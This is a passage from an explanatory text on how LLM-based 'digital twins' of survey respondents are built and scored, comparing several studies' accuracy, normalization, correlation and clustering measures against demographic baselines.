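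The imitation was only partial. In 35 of the 36 cases, the classifier still scored the model that had produced the answers highest, so enough of that model's own style may have survived to account for the claims. But the three anonymous samples shifted the style much more than naming the model did, without shifting the claims any further. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a partial exception, since its claims moved noticeably towards Claude after it was trained on Gemini's imitations of Claude.

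The experiment shows that one model can pick up another's recognisable writing habits without the identity that normally goes with them. Identity here means only what a model calls itself, which is much narrower than a person's identity, and no human author was involved. But a model fine-tuned on the nurse's letters could likewise pick up "alot", the double spaces and "Onwards" while keeping the original chatbot's opinions on hospital spending.

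## How digital twins are built and scored

In studies of digital twins, researchers put a person's interview or survey answers in a model's prompt, ask the model new questions, and compare its answers with the person's own. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so the twin can't score well by copying the person's writing style. The score depends heavily on what the researchers count as a match and which baseline they use.

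### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, using a script other researchers had written for a national interview study. The script had 99 questions, beginning with a request for the person's life story, and the interviewer added 82 follow-up questions on average. Participants spoke about 6,500 words each. They then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American life and opinions, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

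The first version of the study used GPT-4o. A revision from November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5 with a simpler prompt. It contains the transcript, up to four questions and an instruction to answer exactly as the person would. The GPT-4o prompt also included notes the model wrote on each interview in the role of four kinds of social scientist, and instructions to reason step by step, but neither addition made Opus 5.5 more accurate.

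For comparison, the researchers built other twins from five demographic facts (age, gender, race, ideology and party), a short self-description, the person's survey answers, or the interview and survey answers together. The survey-based twins never received the answer to the question they had to predict. In the table, the personality error is the average distance from the person's real scores on a scale from 1 to 5, and the game error is the same measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

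| Source of the prediction | GSS answers matched | Personality error | Game error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| Most common or average answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Twin from self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Twin from survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
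| Twin from interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Interviews and survey answers were about equally useful for the GSS, and each added information the other lacked. Neither helped on the games, such as deciding how much of $5 to share with another participant. The five kinds of twin did not differ significantly in error, and none was clearly more accurate than assuming that everyone plays like the average participant. The interviews may contain little relevant information. When Opus 5.5 searched the transcripts for clues to how people would play, it found a basis for a guess in only 5.5 percent of cases.

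Decision trees, a standard statistical technique much simpler than a language model, did about as well as the best twins on the GSS. They reached 72.6 percent using demographics and each person's other survey answers. The trees had an advantage because they learned from other participants' answers to the question they had to predict, while Opus 5.5 had to rely on its general knowledge. But the trees only pick up regularities such as "people who gave these answers usually gave that one", and don't model how a person thinks. A method that uses only patterns shared by many people can therefore come close to the best twins' 72.8 percent.

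Park and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open-weight model, on other participants' data and answers. Given interviews and survey answers, the model reached 75.2 percent, up from 69.0 percent before fine-tuning. Given demographics alone, the fine-tuned model reached 62.2 percent. The interviews and surveys therefore contain usable information about people that the prompted twins missed.

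### What a twin takes from the interview

To test whether the twins relied on how people talked, Park and colleagues had a language model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts but not the person's wording. Accuracy on the GSS fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 percent. Removing a random 80 percent of the original transcript lowered it to 67.1 percent. Twins built from the full interview had been 9.0 percentage points more accurate than demographic twins, so the summary kept 8.3 points of that gain and a fifth of the transcript kept 6.7. The same pattern had appeared with GPT-4o in the 2024 version of the study. The predictions evidently depend little on how people phrase things, and most of the information the model uses appears more than once in two hours of conversation.

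But a twin can also copy content from the person's transcript. Opus 5.5 read the transcripts of 200 participants and labelled whether each stated or implied the person's answers to the 150 scored GSS questions. On average, a transcript stated the answer to 10.5 percent of the questions and implied it for another 31 percent. One participant mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, so they almost certainly have no supervisor at work. Opinions appeared less often. The transcripts stated about 2 percent of the answers to questions on political attitudes and votes, and stated or implied 26 percent.

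The interview twin was still 5 points more accurate than the demographic twin on questions whose answers the transcript neither stated nor clearly implied. This gain could come from inferences like predicting the nurse's view of school budgets from a story about hospital managers. It could also come from a much simpler inference, because an interview reveals a person's income, health and religion, which are not among the five demographic facts. Each of these places the person more precisely on a dimension that applies to everyone.

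Some of the advantage also reflects the day of the survey more than the person. Participants gave the survey answers in the prompt during the same round as the answers the twin had to predict, so a passing mood or a careless reading could affect both. When Park and colleagues scored the twins against answers given two weeks later, the combined twin fell from 72.8 to 70.7 percent, while the demographic twin stayed at about 60 percent. The combined twin therefore lost roughly a sixth of its lead.

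### Twins from 500 survey questions

Interviewing people for two hours is expensive, and Park and colleagues' transcripts are hard to share because they could identify the participants. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a public alternative, *Twin-2K-500*, by surveying 2,058 Americans in four rounds over about a month, for an average of 2.4 hours per person. The first three rounds contained 500 questions, including 279 on personality, 85 on cognitive ability and 34 on economic preferences, along with well-known experiments on judgement and a pricing study in which people decided whether to buy products at various prices. The fourth round repeated the experiments and the pricing study.

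The twins received a person's other answers as text and had to predict how that person responded to the repeated parts, which made up 17 tasks. Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. For yes-or-no questions, the same formula gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

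Twins running on GPT-4.1-mini were 71.7 percent accurate, and participants matched their own earlier answers with 81.7 percent accuracy. The researchers report a ratio of 87.7 percent. The dozen combinations of model, format and instructions they tried all scored between 67.9 and 71.9 percent. Replacing the full list of answers with a summary lowered accuracy by almost four points, considerably more than summarising the interviews did in Park and colleagues' study. A list of answers to separate questions probably has less repetition than a conversation.

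Companies usually hold records collected for purposes other than building twins. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated this situation with data from 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years. They built twins with three open-weight models and scored them with the same partial-credit measure. The twins were up to 78.8 percent accurate on 183 held-out questions. Accuracy rose with the amount of data about each person, but the gains shrank at the largest amounts. The twins were also more accurate when given all of a person's past answers as a dialogue than when given a narrative summary.

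These percentages are not comparable across studies because a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0 percent in Park and colleagues' GSS results and 83 percent in the other two.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

People don't always give the same answer twice, so it would be unreasonable to expect a twin to match every answer. Normalized accuracy makes an allowance for this:

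normalized accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's test-retest consistency

A value of 1 means the twin predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own answers two weeks later. In 2024, Park and colleagues reported 68.85 percent accuracy for the interview twins and 81.25 percent consistency for the participants. Dividing the first by the second gives the widely quoted figure of 0.85.

That result covered 177 GSS questions. The researchers later removed 27 that the interviewer had also asked in almost the same words, such as whether the person was married. Interview twins do about 3 points better when those questions count. The normalized results for the remaining 150 questions are:

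| Model | Demographics | Survey | Interview | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Replacing GPT-4o with the newer Opus 5.5 improved every kind of twin by about the same amount. The interview twin's lead over the demographic twin in raw accuracy was 9.4 points with GPT-4o and 9.0 points with Opus 5.5. Two years of progress apparently made models better at predicting how Americans in general answer surveys, but no better at using what a particular person had said.

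It is tempting to treat test-retest consistency as the highest score that any twin could reach, but it isn't a strict limit. Suppose the nurse is slightly undecided about a question and answers "agree" on 80 percent of occasions. Her answers on two occasions will match with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

while a twin that always answers "agree" will be right 80 percent of the time. Its normalized accuracy would be 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18. A value near 1 therefore doesn't mean that nothing is left to learn about the person.

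Averaging these ratios over people can distort them further. The combined twin's personality scores had an average correlation of 0.86 with the participants' scores, and the participants' two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95 with each other. Dividing 0.86 by 0.95 gives 0.91, but the published normalized value is 1.00. The researchers probably divided separately for each person before averaging, which would let a few inconsistent people with small denominators raise the average. The revised paper moves normalized accuracy to the supplement and puts the raw figures in the main text.

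### Subtracting what anyone could guess

Normalized accuracy also gives a twin credit for answers that require no information about the person. A fairer ratio subtracts a baseline from both numbers, as Garg's score for probes did. For the interview twin, with random guessing as the baseline, this is

(69.4 − 35) / (79.5 − 35) = 34.4 / 44.5 ≈ 0.77

Random guessing is still a weak baseline. Giving the most common answer to each question, with no information about individual participants, would match 59.3 percent of their answers. The table shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The researchers do not report the corrected values, which are rough calculations from the published averages.

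| Prediction | No correction | Minus random guessing | Minus most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, most common answer for everyone | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0 |
| GSS, twin from demographics | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| GSS, twin from interview | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| GSS, twin from interview and survey | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.88 | 0.56 | not available |

Giving every participant the same set of answers scores 0.75 without the correction. The demographic twin, which appears to be three-quarters as good as the person, barely beats that baseline. The interview twin closes half the gap between the most common answer and the person's own consistency. This is still a substantial result, and describing it this way is much more informative than reporting 0.87.

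The interview twins and the Twin-2K-500 twins look equally good in the first column and very different in the second, mainly because of partial credit for close answers. On a five-point scale, a random guess scores 70 percent on average when the person chose the middle option and 50 percent when the person chose either end. Random guessing scored 59.2 percent in Toubia and colleagues' tasks. The twins scored 12.5 points above that, while the participants' own consistency was only 22.5 points above it.

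### Correlation across questions and across people

Many studies report a correlation as well as an accuracy, and there are two ways to calculate one. Write *t* for a twin's answer and *a* for the person's answer:

across questions: take one person, and correlate t with a over all the questions  
across people: take one question, and correlate t with a over all the people

The two scores can give opposite impressions of the same twins. Suppose the nurse, a shopkeeper and a student rate four statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and their three twins all give the same generic answers.

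| Statement | Nurse | Shopkeeper | Student | Generic sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals should get more public money | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| My neighbours can be trusted | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Schools should get more public money | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Managers spend public money well | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation with the generic sheet | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | |

Across questions, the sheet appears to describe each person very well. Everyone in the example likes hospitals and distrusts managers, so any sheet with that general pattern will correlate highly with their answers. The sheet's accuracy with partial credit is 89 percent.

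The sheet doesn't predict how people differ from one another. The nurse, the shopkeeper and the student give 7, 6 and 5 for hospitals, while their "twins" all give 6. The correlation across people can't be calculated because the twins' answers don't vary. The nurse's twin predicts the shopkeeper exactly as well as the shopkeeper's own twin does. If the twin-maker added random variation to each sheet to make it look personal, the correlation would be zero on average.

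Park and colleagues report personality correlations of the first type. They correlated each participant's five trait scores with the twin's five scores and averaged the results over participants. But personality scores also follow a typical pattern. In Twin-2K-500, people scored on average about 4.0 for agreeableness and 3.9 for conscientiousness, but only 2.9 for extraversion and 2.7 for neuroticism. A twin with those scores would correlate well with most people. This helps explain how the demographic twins reached a correlation of 0.73 even though giving everyone the average scores would have produced no more error. When the model received the interview and survey answers, the average error fell from 0.65 to 0.47 and the correlation rose from 0.73 to 0.86. The fall in error is better evidence than the rise in correlation that the model had learned something about individuals.

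Kinzinger and Hartmann calculated the rank correlation across people, and their best twins reached 0.59. They also found that letting a model reason before it answered raised this correlation without changing accuracy, so the two measures capture different things. When Peng and colleagues tested twins across 19 studies, accuracy was about 0.75 but the correlation across people was about 0.20.

Some tasks in Twin-2K-500 show how that can happen. In a choice between two lotteries, all the twins took the safer one, while the real participants were split. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of the twins gave the correct number. Twins that all give the same answer still earn credit whenever a participant gave it too, but their answers contain no information about how the participants differ.

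Correlation has a limitation too, because it doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. If the twins of the nurse, the shopkeeper and the student gave 6.1, 6.0 and 5.9 for hospitals, their correlation with the real answers would be a perfect 1. Researchers therefore also check the spread of the answers. In Park and colleagues' data, the demographic twins' answers to a GSS question had on average 70 percent of the standard deviation of the participants' answers, and the combined twins' had 87 percent. The demographic twins also differed from one another in too few ways. A single underlying dimension accounted for 43 percent of the variation in their answers, compared with 24 percent for the combined twins and 14 percent for the real people.

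A further check compares each twin with a generic simulation that has no information about the person. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants. The demographic twins matched the generic simulation's answers 75 percent of the time and their own person's answers 61 percent of the time. The combined twins matched the generic simulation 64 percent of the time and their own person 73 percent of the time, so an interview and a few hundred survey answers were enough to make the model answer more like the specific person than like its default respondent.

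Even a high correlation across people doesn't show that a twin models the individual rather than just a group they belong to. Twins given only each person's political party would rank people roughly correctly on gun control, as a probe that detected only party would with members of Congress.

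## How much personal data adds to a prediction from demographics

A person's interview or survey answers are useful to a twin only if they make its predictions more accurate than predictions from her demographics alone. In the largest test of this, the answers added very little. Later tests found bigger gains, mostly when the new questions resembled the data the model already had about the person.

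### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who already had twins in Twin-2K-500, the public set built from 500 survey questions. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of these people took part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, misinformation and privacy. The researchers preregistered the studies, recording the designs and 164 outcomes in advance. The outcomes included how willing a person was to share a particular article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job. Each twin then received the same survey as its human counterpart, including any random variations in the questions.

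GPT-4.1 answered as three kinds of twin. The full twin had the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters. The demographic twin had 14 facts, including age, income, religion and party. The third had no information about the person, so its answers show the model's defaults. The accuracy scores in the table give partial credit for near misses, and the correlation is calculated across people.

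| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full data improved accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over no data and by 0.2 points over demographics, but the second difference was not statistically significant. The correlation rose more clearly, to 0.197, which is still low. The twins without personal data reached 0.080 only because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers, like theirs, varied with the version.

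The twins also predicted group averages poorly. Their average answer to a question was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human average. The researchers estimated that surveying roughly ten people would give a similar error.

### How correlation can rise without accuracy

Peng and colleagues explain the difference between the two columns with an example of two people who have similar demographics. One answers 2 and the other 4 when asked how much they feel a lack of control, on a scale from 1 to 7.

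| | First person | Second person | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real answer | 2 | 4 | |
| Demographic twin | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Full twin | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The demographic twins don't distinguish between the two people. The full twins' answers are in the right order and the right distance apart, but both are a point too high, so the average error is unchanged. Similarly, for a real outcome of this kind, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

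There is also a more general reason, which the researchers don't discuss. When a prediction correlates only weakly with the truth, even ideal scaling leaves most of the error in place:

typical error = σ × √(1 − r²)

Here σ is the spread of people's answers and *r* is the correlation. Raising *r* from 0.145 to 0.197 reduces the typical error by 0.9 percent. The demographic twins missed by 0.254 of the scale on average, and 0.9 percent of that is about 0.002, which matches the mega-study's gain in accuracy. The match is partly luck, since the twins were not ideally scaled and the formula uses squared errors. But it shows that the nearly unchanged accuracy and the low correlation are largely the same finding, and that accuracy is a poor measure for detecting a small amount of information about individuals.

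### The pull towards the base model

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions, the first of which is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. They compare the base model to a statistical prior, a starting belief that evidence should revise. On this account, 500 answers from the nurse move the model in the right direction but not far enough.

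They also measured the average distance between the full twins' answers and three other sets of answers, as a fraction of the scale:

| Distance from the full twin to | Average |
|---|---|
| The demographic twin | 0.132 |
| The twin with no personal data | 0.175 |
| The person | 0.252 |

The full twins' answers were closer to the model's default answers than to those of the people they represented, and closer still to the demographic twins' answers. The researchers call this second distortion stereotyping, because the full twins seem to rely more on demographics than on the other information in the prompt.

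These comparisons are weaker evidence against the twins than they seem, since a twin can fail both tests simply because people are hard to predict. Suppose a statistician makes the best possible prediction of each person's answer from data that correlates with it at *r*. The predictions differ from the overall average by about *r* × σ and from the person's answer by about √(1 − r²) × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the real answers. Unless *r* is above 0.71, the predictions are closer to the average than to the person's answer. They also vary less than the real answers do. Too little variation is still a fault if the twins are meant to stand in for a population, because a simulated population should be as varied as the real one.

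Comparing the two tables shows that adding the personal data changed the twins' answers by 0.175 of the scale on average, but brought them only 0.014 closer to the person's own. Some of the change is random variation between runs. Much of the rest must have failed to bring the answers closer, so making the model respond more strongly to personal data would not be enough to make the twins accurate.

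### Three other distortions

The third distortion is representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits.

The fourth is ideological. The twins were more likely than the participants to agree that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for other people's health care. They also viewed technology more favourably, accepting hiring by algorithm more readily and finding targeted advertising less intrusive. In a study of hidden fees, conservatives supported regulation less than liberals did among both participants and twins, but the liberals' twins supported it more strongly than the liberals themselves.

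Peng and colleagues call the fifth hyper-rationality. The twins were nearly always right on questions with correct answers, such as how marketplace fees work, while the people often weren't. Unlike the twins, people also showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option makes a similar but better one more popular.

The twins did behave irrationally when the experiment was famous. Two tests of the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, show this best. The twins showed a strong default effect for organ donation, the subject of a classic 2003 experiment, but none in a newer test about green energy. The real participants showed the effect for green energy but not for organ donation. Similarly, a reminder to think about accuracy made the twins better at sharing true headlines over false ones, as earlier research would predict, but had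 no reliable effect on the people.

The twins matched published results better on famous experiments than on new ones, probably because of leakage, meaning that the training data contained the famous results and the model reproduced them. Twins can reproduce a published result without matching the participants, so tests that use only classic experiments could easily overestimate them.

### Other models and settings

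The researchers tried to improve the result by using GPT-5, DeepSeek, several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. They also replaced the full record with a summary a tenth as long, which worked about as well. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did worse. The original GPT-4.1 achieved the best correlation, 0.232, with an accuracy of 0.752, when its temperature was set to 0, which makes a model choose its most probable answer nearly every time.

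None of the models in this list is current. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reran all 19 studies with GPT-5-mini, using 300 twins in each, but checked only whether the twins completed the surveys properly. The whole run cost about $60, and the mega-study's human answers are public, so testing a stronger model against them would be cheap.

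### People at the extremes

Averages can also hide which people a twin gets wrong. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) looked at this in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, using 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test. They gave a model each user's posts, typically about 870 words, and had it fill in a 60-item questionnaire as that user. They turned its answers into scores from 1 to 5 on five traits and compared these with the user's real scores.

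For openness, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 when it had the posts and answered one item at a time. Random draws from the scores of a large population gave 0.68. This gap is only weak evidence that GPT-4 learned something from the posts, because its error without them was 0.58 and two smaller models without posts reached 0.47. Random draws are also an easy baseline to beat, because their scatter adds to the error.

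Splitting the users by their real openness scores shows what happened:

| Users' real openness | GPT-4's average error |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1.1 |
| Middle half | 0.4 |
| Highest quarter | 0.2 |

The typical user in this sample scored 4.25 out of 5. A model that gave everyone a high score would therefore produce much the same pattern, with good predictions on average but poor ones for people who dislike novelty. Across the traits, the models were usually more accurate near the middle of the range and often failed at one or both ends.

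Di Cursi and colleagues then replaced the posts with the user's real trait scores, so the models no longer had to infer personality from text. GPT-4 could turn the scores into suitable answers across the whole range for extraversion and neuroticism, but did so less consistently for the other traits. The three smaller models mostly could not. For those models, at least, part of the failure was in using information about a person rather than in extracting it. Longer samples of a user's posts did not reliably reduce the error.

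The models are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the others are versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The sample is small, 870 words of Facebook posts is little evidence, and the study had no demographic twin for comparison. It gives good reason to report errors separately for unusual people, but it is a weak guide to what a current model would do with a long interview.

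### Held-out questions from the same survey

Personal data helped much more in the German Socio-Economic Panel. Kinzinger and Hartmann gave every twin 38 demographic items, then added as many as 728 other answers. When Qwen 3, an open-weight model, reasoned before each answer, the full data raised accuracy from 0.717 to 0.767 and the correlation across people from 0.299 to 0.590. The demographic baseline was more detailed than the mega-study's, so a weak baseline can't explain the gain.

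In a version without reasoning, the same model scored about 0.65 with no personal data, 0.706 with demographics and 0.762 with everything. Going from demographics to full data added 8.6 points on the questions that were hardest to answer without personal data and 2.2 points on the easiest. This makes sense, because knowing the individual matters most when her answer differs from the usual one. Whether the twins' answers varied less than the humans' depended on the model. Averaged over all the set-ups, the twins' spread was 99 percent of the human spread for Qwen 3, 107 percent for Ministral 3 and 88 percent for Gemma 4.

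Kinzinger and Hartmann suggest that the German data contain more information about individuals than Twin-2K-500. How they chose the test questions matters at least as much. They randomly divided 911 questions from one survey, using four-fifths to build the twins and the rest to test them. They removed near-duplicates, but related questions still ended up in both sets. About 22 percent of the test questions concerned migration and integration, 16 percent housing and household equipment, and 15 percent employment. If a twin's prompt contains a dozen answers about someone's job, another fact about that job is fairly easy to guess.

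The test questions were also easier to predict than those in the mega-study. Even the demographic twins reached a correlation of 0.299, about 50% higher than the full twins in the mega-study. So a correlation of 0.590 on facts about a person's household doesn't show that the same twin could predict her reaction to an unfamiliar advertisement.

### Replacing some of the human answers

A researcher with too few participants might hope to fill the gap with twins. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, worked out how good the twins would have to be. They used an established method that never treats a twin's answer as a human one. It takes the average answer of many twins, then corrects it with the average difference between human and twin among the people for whom both answers exist. The correction removes bias, but it makes the estimate more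 precise only if the twins can predict which people will answer above or below the average:

share of variance removed = ρ² / (1 + n/N)

Here *n* is the number of people who gave answers, *N* is the number of extra twins, and ρ is the correlation between human and twin answers. In an experiment with two conditions, the researchers calculate ρ after subtracting each condition's average from the answers, so a twin that reacts to the condition as most people do does not raise ρ by doing so. The mega-study's correlations do include such reactions, which is how twins without personal data scored above zero.

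Wang and colleagues applied this to 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500, using the released answers from GPT-4.1-mini twins. The median ρ was 0.028. In the framing experiment, which presents a choice in two ways, the change in framing shifted human answers by 0.76 standard deviations and twin answers by 0.94. The twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, but ρ was 0.003, so their answers contained almost no information about who would answer unusually. The highest ρ of the 12, 0.260, came from an experiment in which the twins' average effect went in the wrong direction.

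To make up for a sample that is 10 percent too small, ρ must exceed about 0.32 (ρ² > 0.10). None of the 12 reached that, and none of the 500 simulated trials per experiment succeeded at the original sample sizes. Even with unlimited twins, the highest ρ, 0.260, would reduce the number of human answers needed by only about 7 percent.

The researchers then chose a subject where personal information should help more. They had six models predict how Democrats and Republicans rated each other, and how each side thought the other would rate it, in a survey of 1,056 people. GPT-5.4 did best, with an average ρ of 0.222, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.017. The survey did not collect long personal histories like those in Twin-2K-500, so these results are better evidence about newer models and relevant demographics than about rich personal data.

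Human answers are noisy, which lowers ρ for any predictor, and the main test covers only one set of twins from a fairly small model. These limitations don't help a researcher decide whether these twins can replace participants, but they do leave open how well a better twin would do.

### Why the interview twins look better

Personal data improved on demographics by up to 12 percentage points in Park and colleagues' study, but by 0.2 points in the mega-study. This gap has several causes.

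One difference between the studies is the demographic baseline. Park and colleagues gave their demographic twins five facts, while the mega-study's twins had 14. The extra facts included income, education, marital status, employment and religious attendance, and the General Social Survey (GSS) asks about topics like these. Some of what counts as a gain from the interview in Park and colleagues' study would therefore already have been in the mega-study's baseline.

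The correlations are also calculated differently, since Park and colleagues' 0.86 for personality is not a correlation across people. That can't explain the whole gap, because their correlation of 0.64 for GSS questions with ordered answers does seem to be across people and is still far above 0.197.

The most important difference between the studies is probably how closely the questions resemble the personal data. The table compares predictions from demographics with predictions from the fullest data in each study. The German figures are for Qwen 3 with reasoning.

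| Test | Relation to the personal data | Demographics | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSS, share matched | Similar topics | 60.4% | 72.8% |
| German panel, accuracy | Random questions from the same survey | 0.717 | 0.767 |
| Mega-study, accuracy | New studies | 0.746 | 0.748 |
| Economic games, average error | A different kind of task | 0.27 | 0.29 |

The first and last rows come from the same people, the same model and the same personal data. That data helped a great deal in predicting attitudes and circumstances, but not in predicting how people divide money. The interview format doesn't explain the gap with the mega-study, because survey answers alone did as well on the GSS. A stronger model doesn't explain it either, because the interview's lead was just as large with GPT-4o.

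Rich data did reduce several of the mega-study's distortions. In a test for stereotyping, twins built from people's short descriptions of themselves agreed with the demographic twin 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 3.6 points more often than with the demographic twin. The gap in accuracy between education groups shrank from 6.9 to 2.7 points, although the gap by religious attendance grew. Demographic twins exaggerated the effects of five experiments by a median factor of 8.2, compared with 4.9 for the richer twins. Rich data did not reduce the twins' hyper-rationality in the games.

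So the nurse's interview would probably help a twin predict her views on hospitals, and perhaps on schools. It is much less certain that it would help predict kinds of decisions the interview didn't cover. A decisive test would be to interview people who had answered the mega-study's questions, build twins from those interviews, and give the twins the same questions.

### What a correlation of 0.2 is worth

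Personal data can carry information about individuals even when it improves predictions only slightly on average. In the mega-study, the correlation between twins and people was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, too many to be plausibly due to chance. The correlation was substantial for some outcomes, such as the feeling of lacking control.

Answers to the new questions may also have been close to unpredictable. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a decision-tree method, on the same personal data and other participants' answers to each question. Even when it was trained on 650 people, its predictions had a correlation below 0.29 with the actual answers. The twins, which had no answers to the new question, matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people and the accuracy of XGBoost trained on about 75. Much of the shortfall therefore comes from the 500 answers, which contain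 limited information about how someone will respond to an unfamiliar study.

People's inconsistency further limits how accurate predictions can be. If people's answers to a question correlate at only 0.5 with their own answers two weeks later, even predictions from a perfect model of their stable views would correlate with their answers at only about √0.5, or 0.71.

The practical value is easier to judge as a bet on which of two randomly chosen people will score higher. If the scores follow bell curves,

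chance of being right = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

This gives 56.3 percent for the full twins and 54.6 percent for the demographic twins, compared with 70.1 percent for the best correlation in the German study. The extra 1.7 points are almost no use for a single pair, but they matter more over thousands of people. If the full twins' predictions were used to pick the top tenth of the population on an outcome, that group's actual scores would average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.25 using the demographic twins' predictions.

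This signal separates people with the same demographics, but it need not come from structure specific to one person. More than half of the questions in Twin-2K-500 come from personality tests that place people on 26 scales, and XGBoost got its results from patterns that hold across many participants. A twin could achieve the whole improvement over demographics by placing the nurse accurately on those 26 scales, without representing anything unique to her.

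## Whether a digital twin decides the way the person does

Suppose the nurse and a shopkeeper both turn down a $12 jar of coffee. The nurse thinks $12 is too much for any coffee, while the shopkeeper distrusts the brand. A twin that answers "no" for each of them is right both times, whether or not it has learned their reasons. At that price, their choices differ only if the brand changes, because the shopkeeper would buy similar coffee from another company and the nurse would still refuse.

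Scoring each answer separately can't reveal when a digital twin gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The error should show up across its answers, because people's reasons carry over from one question to the next. For example, someone who turns down an expensive coffee to save money will probably turn down expensive shampoo too.

### How answers hang together

A set of digital twins can give the right percentages for every question and still get wrong which answers occur together in the same person. If half of all shoppers refuse the coffee and half refuse the shampoo, the share of shoppers who refuse both could be anywhere from zero to half.

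Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested digital twins of people in the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households. They built each twin from a person's answers before 2023 and had it predict that person's later answers. In one test, the twins had answers from one-off surveys and predicted answers to the panel's recurring questions on subjects such as health, work and politics. The other test did the reverse. Each test used 500 people.

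To measure how the answers hang together, the researchers treated each person's answers as one long list. They used k-means, a standard method for grouping similar lists, to sort the real people into at most seven groups, and then sorted the twins separately. For every pair of people, they checked whether both groupings put the pair together or both kept it apart. The share of pairs on which the groupings agree is the Rand index, RI. Two random groupings also agree on many pairs, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance:

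ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4. The distance column compares the overall spread of twins' and people's answers to each question, and 0 means the two spreads are identical.

| Information about the person | Answers matched | Distance from real distribution | ARI |
|---|---|---|---|
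| Recurring questions: none | 47.8% | 0.530 | 0.011 |
| Recurring questions: 34 background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 | 0.000 |
| Recurring questions: background, profile and relevant past answers | 53.1% | 0.306 | 0.000 |
| One-off surveys: none | 44.5% | 0.537 | 0.067 |
| One-off surveys: 34 background facts | 44.6% | 0.416 | 0.044 |
| One-off surveys: background, profile and relevant past answers | 45.2% | 0.399 | 0.169 |

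Personal information brought the overall distributions much closer to the real ones but raised the share of matched answers by a few percentage points at most. On the recurring questions, the twins' groups were essentially unrelated to the real groups. Of the 12 combinations of model and personal data, nine had an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 0.000, and the best, using Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 0.133. Past answers helped on the one-off surveys, where Claude Haiku reached 0.316, but the paper's appendix gives lower values for these surveys than its results table, so it is uncertain how much they helped.

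An adjusted Rand index (ARI) near zero is weaker evidence against the twins than it looks. Twins that get half of the individual answers wrong will usually end up in the wrong groups, so the low score partly reflects the failure to predict individuals. K-means also produces groups when people form a continuum, and small changes in the answers can change those groups. Grouping the same people's answers from two different years and measuring the agreement would give a useful ceiling, but the results tables do not include this comparison.

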